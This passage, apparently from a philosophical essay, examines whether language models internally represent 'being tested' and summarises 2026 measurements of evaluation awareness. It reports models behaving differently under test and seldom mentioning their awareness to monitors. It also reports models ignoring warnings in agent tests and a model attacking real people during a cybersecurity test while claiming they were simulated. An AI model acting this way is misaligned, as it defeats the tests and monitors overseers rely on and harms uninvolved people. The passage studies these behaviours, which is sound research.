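Tests differ from conversations in several ways at once. Suppose a model has three perpendicular directions: b for the belief that it is being tested, a for artificial-looking prompts, and f for the formatting typical of benchmarks. If all three are more active on tests by the same amount, v points along b + a + f, and steering with v changes all three equally. If the model has no such belief, b does not exist and v points along a + f. It still separates the tests from the conversations, and adding it may still change the model's behavior.

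Šekrst and Geld make this objection to the evidence from natural language autoencoders. Anthropic's researchers found that an autoencoder's descriptions mentioned testing more often on test transcripts than on real ones, and that these mentions rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model or made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they point out that a state that tracks artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to all these changes in the same way.

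Formatting explains part of what models do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured how well open models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers swapped the formats of the two kinds of transcript, the best result was only 0.622. Rewording a set of questions neutrally disrupted 13 of 36 models.

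Inside the models, however, a probe trained on the original format still scored at least 0.98 after the rewording. So the models have an internal signal that doesn't depend on the exact layout, although it might depend on subject matter, which rewording preserves. Steering an 8-billion-parameter model along the direction at several layers also affected its behaviour on three tasks, including how often it complied with harmful requests, while random directions had no effect. This shows that the direction influences the model's behaviour, but not that it represents testing.

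Better evidence would come from cases in which the candidate contents separate:

| What the state might represent | An artificial-looking task, with good evidence that it is not a test | A natural-looking task, with good evidence that it is a test | A real user's multiple-choice question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark formatting | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| An artificial prompt | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
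| The subject of testing | Active | Active | Inactive |
| That the model is being tested | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

The third row is the counterpart of "kill" and "humans". Evidence that something is not a test still brings up the subject of tests, so a feature for that subject should be active in the first two cases. The evidence also has to be convincing, because a suspicious model might take a bare assurance that a task is real as a further sign that it is a test. Researchers would do better to provide records that the model can check.

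The result of an experiment like this doesn't depend on the researchers' purpose. If the state followed the second row, "it believes it is being tested" would be the wrong description whatever they wanted to explain. The realist is right to that extent, and Egan's account agrees, because it treats what a state varies with as part of the theory proper. The researchers' purpose matters when they decide whether the distinction is worth testing, and when they choose among descriptions that imply the same row.

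### What the 2026 measurements counted

Published figures for evaluation awareness differ widely, partly because some measure whether a model can recognise a test and others measure whether it mentions one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said it was aware of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

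In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some of them are weakening faster than the institute expected. The figures for Opus 4.6 show one reason for concern, since monitors often read a model's written reasoning and will learn little about its awareness of tests if the model seldom mentions that awareness.

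Anthropic applied its own measure to a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This measure counts only awareness that the model uses, as Harding's second criterion requires. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much, or in what direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% is also hard to compare with AISI's 80% for Opus 4.6, because AISI's figure measures only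 whether the model recognised tests.

Anthropic also acknowledges that its measurements are imperfect. Its risk report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Similarly, OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

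The clearest evidence that finer content matters comes from a November OpenAI study, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen examined whether six models respected warnings while working as programming agents, comparing a test with roughly similar cases from real use. The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect them to behave better when they thought somebody was checking.

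Models respected warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting them, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. A model that expects planted instructions may well mistake a warning for one and ignore it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* cautiously concludes that a model's belief about the purpose of a test can help explain the gap. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, since whatever led a model to suspect hidden instructions might also have made the warning easier to dismiss.

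### Steering, predicting and saying what a model believes

For steering, a rough label is usually enough. An engineer who wants an agent to be more careful needs a direction that reliably increases its care, but doesn't need to know whether the direction represents tests or artificial prompts. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing evaluation awareness increases covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduces that behaviour. Someone who wants only that effect can treat the label as a gloss in Egan's sense.

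The label has to be more precise if researchers steer a model to find out how it would behave when it thinks nobody is testing it. Suppose they subtract v and the model misbehaves more often. If v represents only artificial prompts, the model may still believe it is being tested, and in that case the change must have another cause. The intervention has the same effect whether v represents tests or only artificial prompts, but the two readings have different implications for the model's behaviour in real use.

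To predict how a model will behave in new settings, researchers have to know which of the co-occurring properties its state tracks. A state that tracks how artificial a prompt is will become less active as developers make their tests more realistic, but a belief about being tested might stay active if the model finds other evidence. OpenAI's results suggest that prediction requires an even more precise statement of the content, because "I am being tested" does not determine whether a model will behave better or worse. The models in Hobbhahn's report behaved better when they were aware of a test, while those in the OpenAI study respected fewer warnings. The difference may be partly because they had different beliefs about what the tests were for.

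Narrow content is enough for this kind of prediction. To make tests harder to recognise, OpenAI has its models continue real conversations, with identifying details removed and tool responses simulated. If the simulation were perfect, a model would receive the same text in the test as in real use, so its activations and behaviour would also be the same. The thought "I am being tested" would be true only in the test, and an observer would have to look outside the model to find out whether it was true.

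To say what a model believes, we need the attitude and the exact proposition, and sometimes also the mode of presentation, meaning how the model thinks of what the proposition is about. Suppose a model reads that Claude Mythos 5.2 is undergoing safety tests today. If it is Mythos 5.2 but doesn't know this, it may not suspect that it is being tested itself. Believing "Mythos 5.2 is being tested" and believing "I am being tested" can lead it to act differently, even though both beliefs are about the same model. The philosopher John Perry made the same point about people in 1979. He described following a trail of spilt sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, and stopping only when he realised that he was that shopper.

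An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows why the exact proposition can matter. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on unsound grounds, that the people were simulated. "This is a test" and "nobody real will be harmed" are usually true together, but in the original incident only the first was true. A monitor that logged only "the model believes it is being tested" would have recorded a true belief and missed the dangerous assumption.

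Mythos 5 may not even have believed that the people were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It may have believed the people were simulated while working and real when questioned, or it may have written that they were simulated as an excuse for finishing the task. The attack would be explained by a factual mistake in the first case and by the model's goals in the second, so the two call for different remedies. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.
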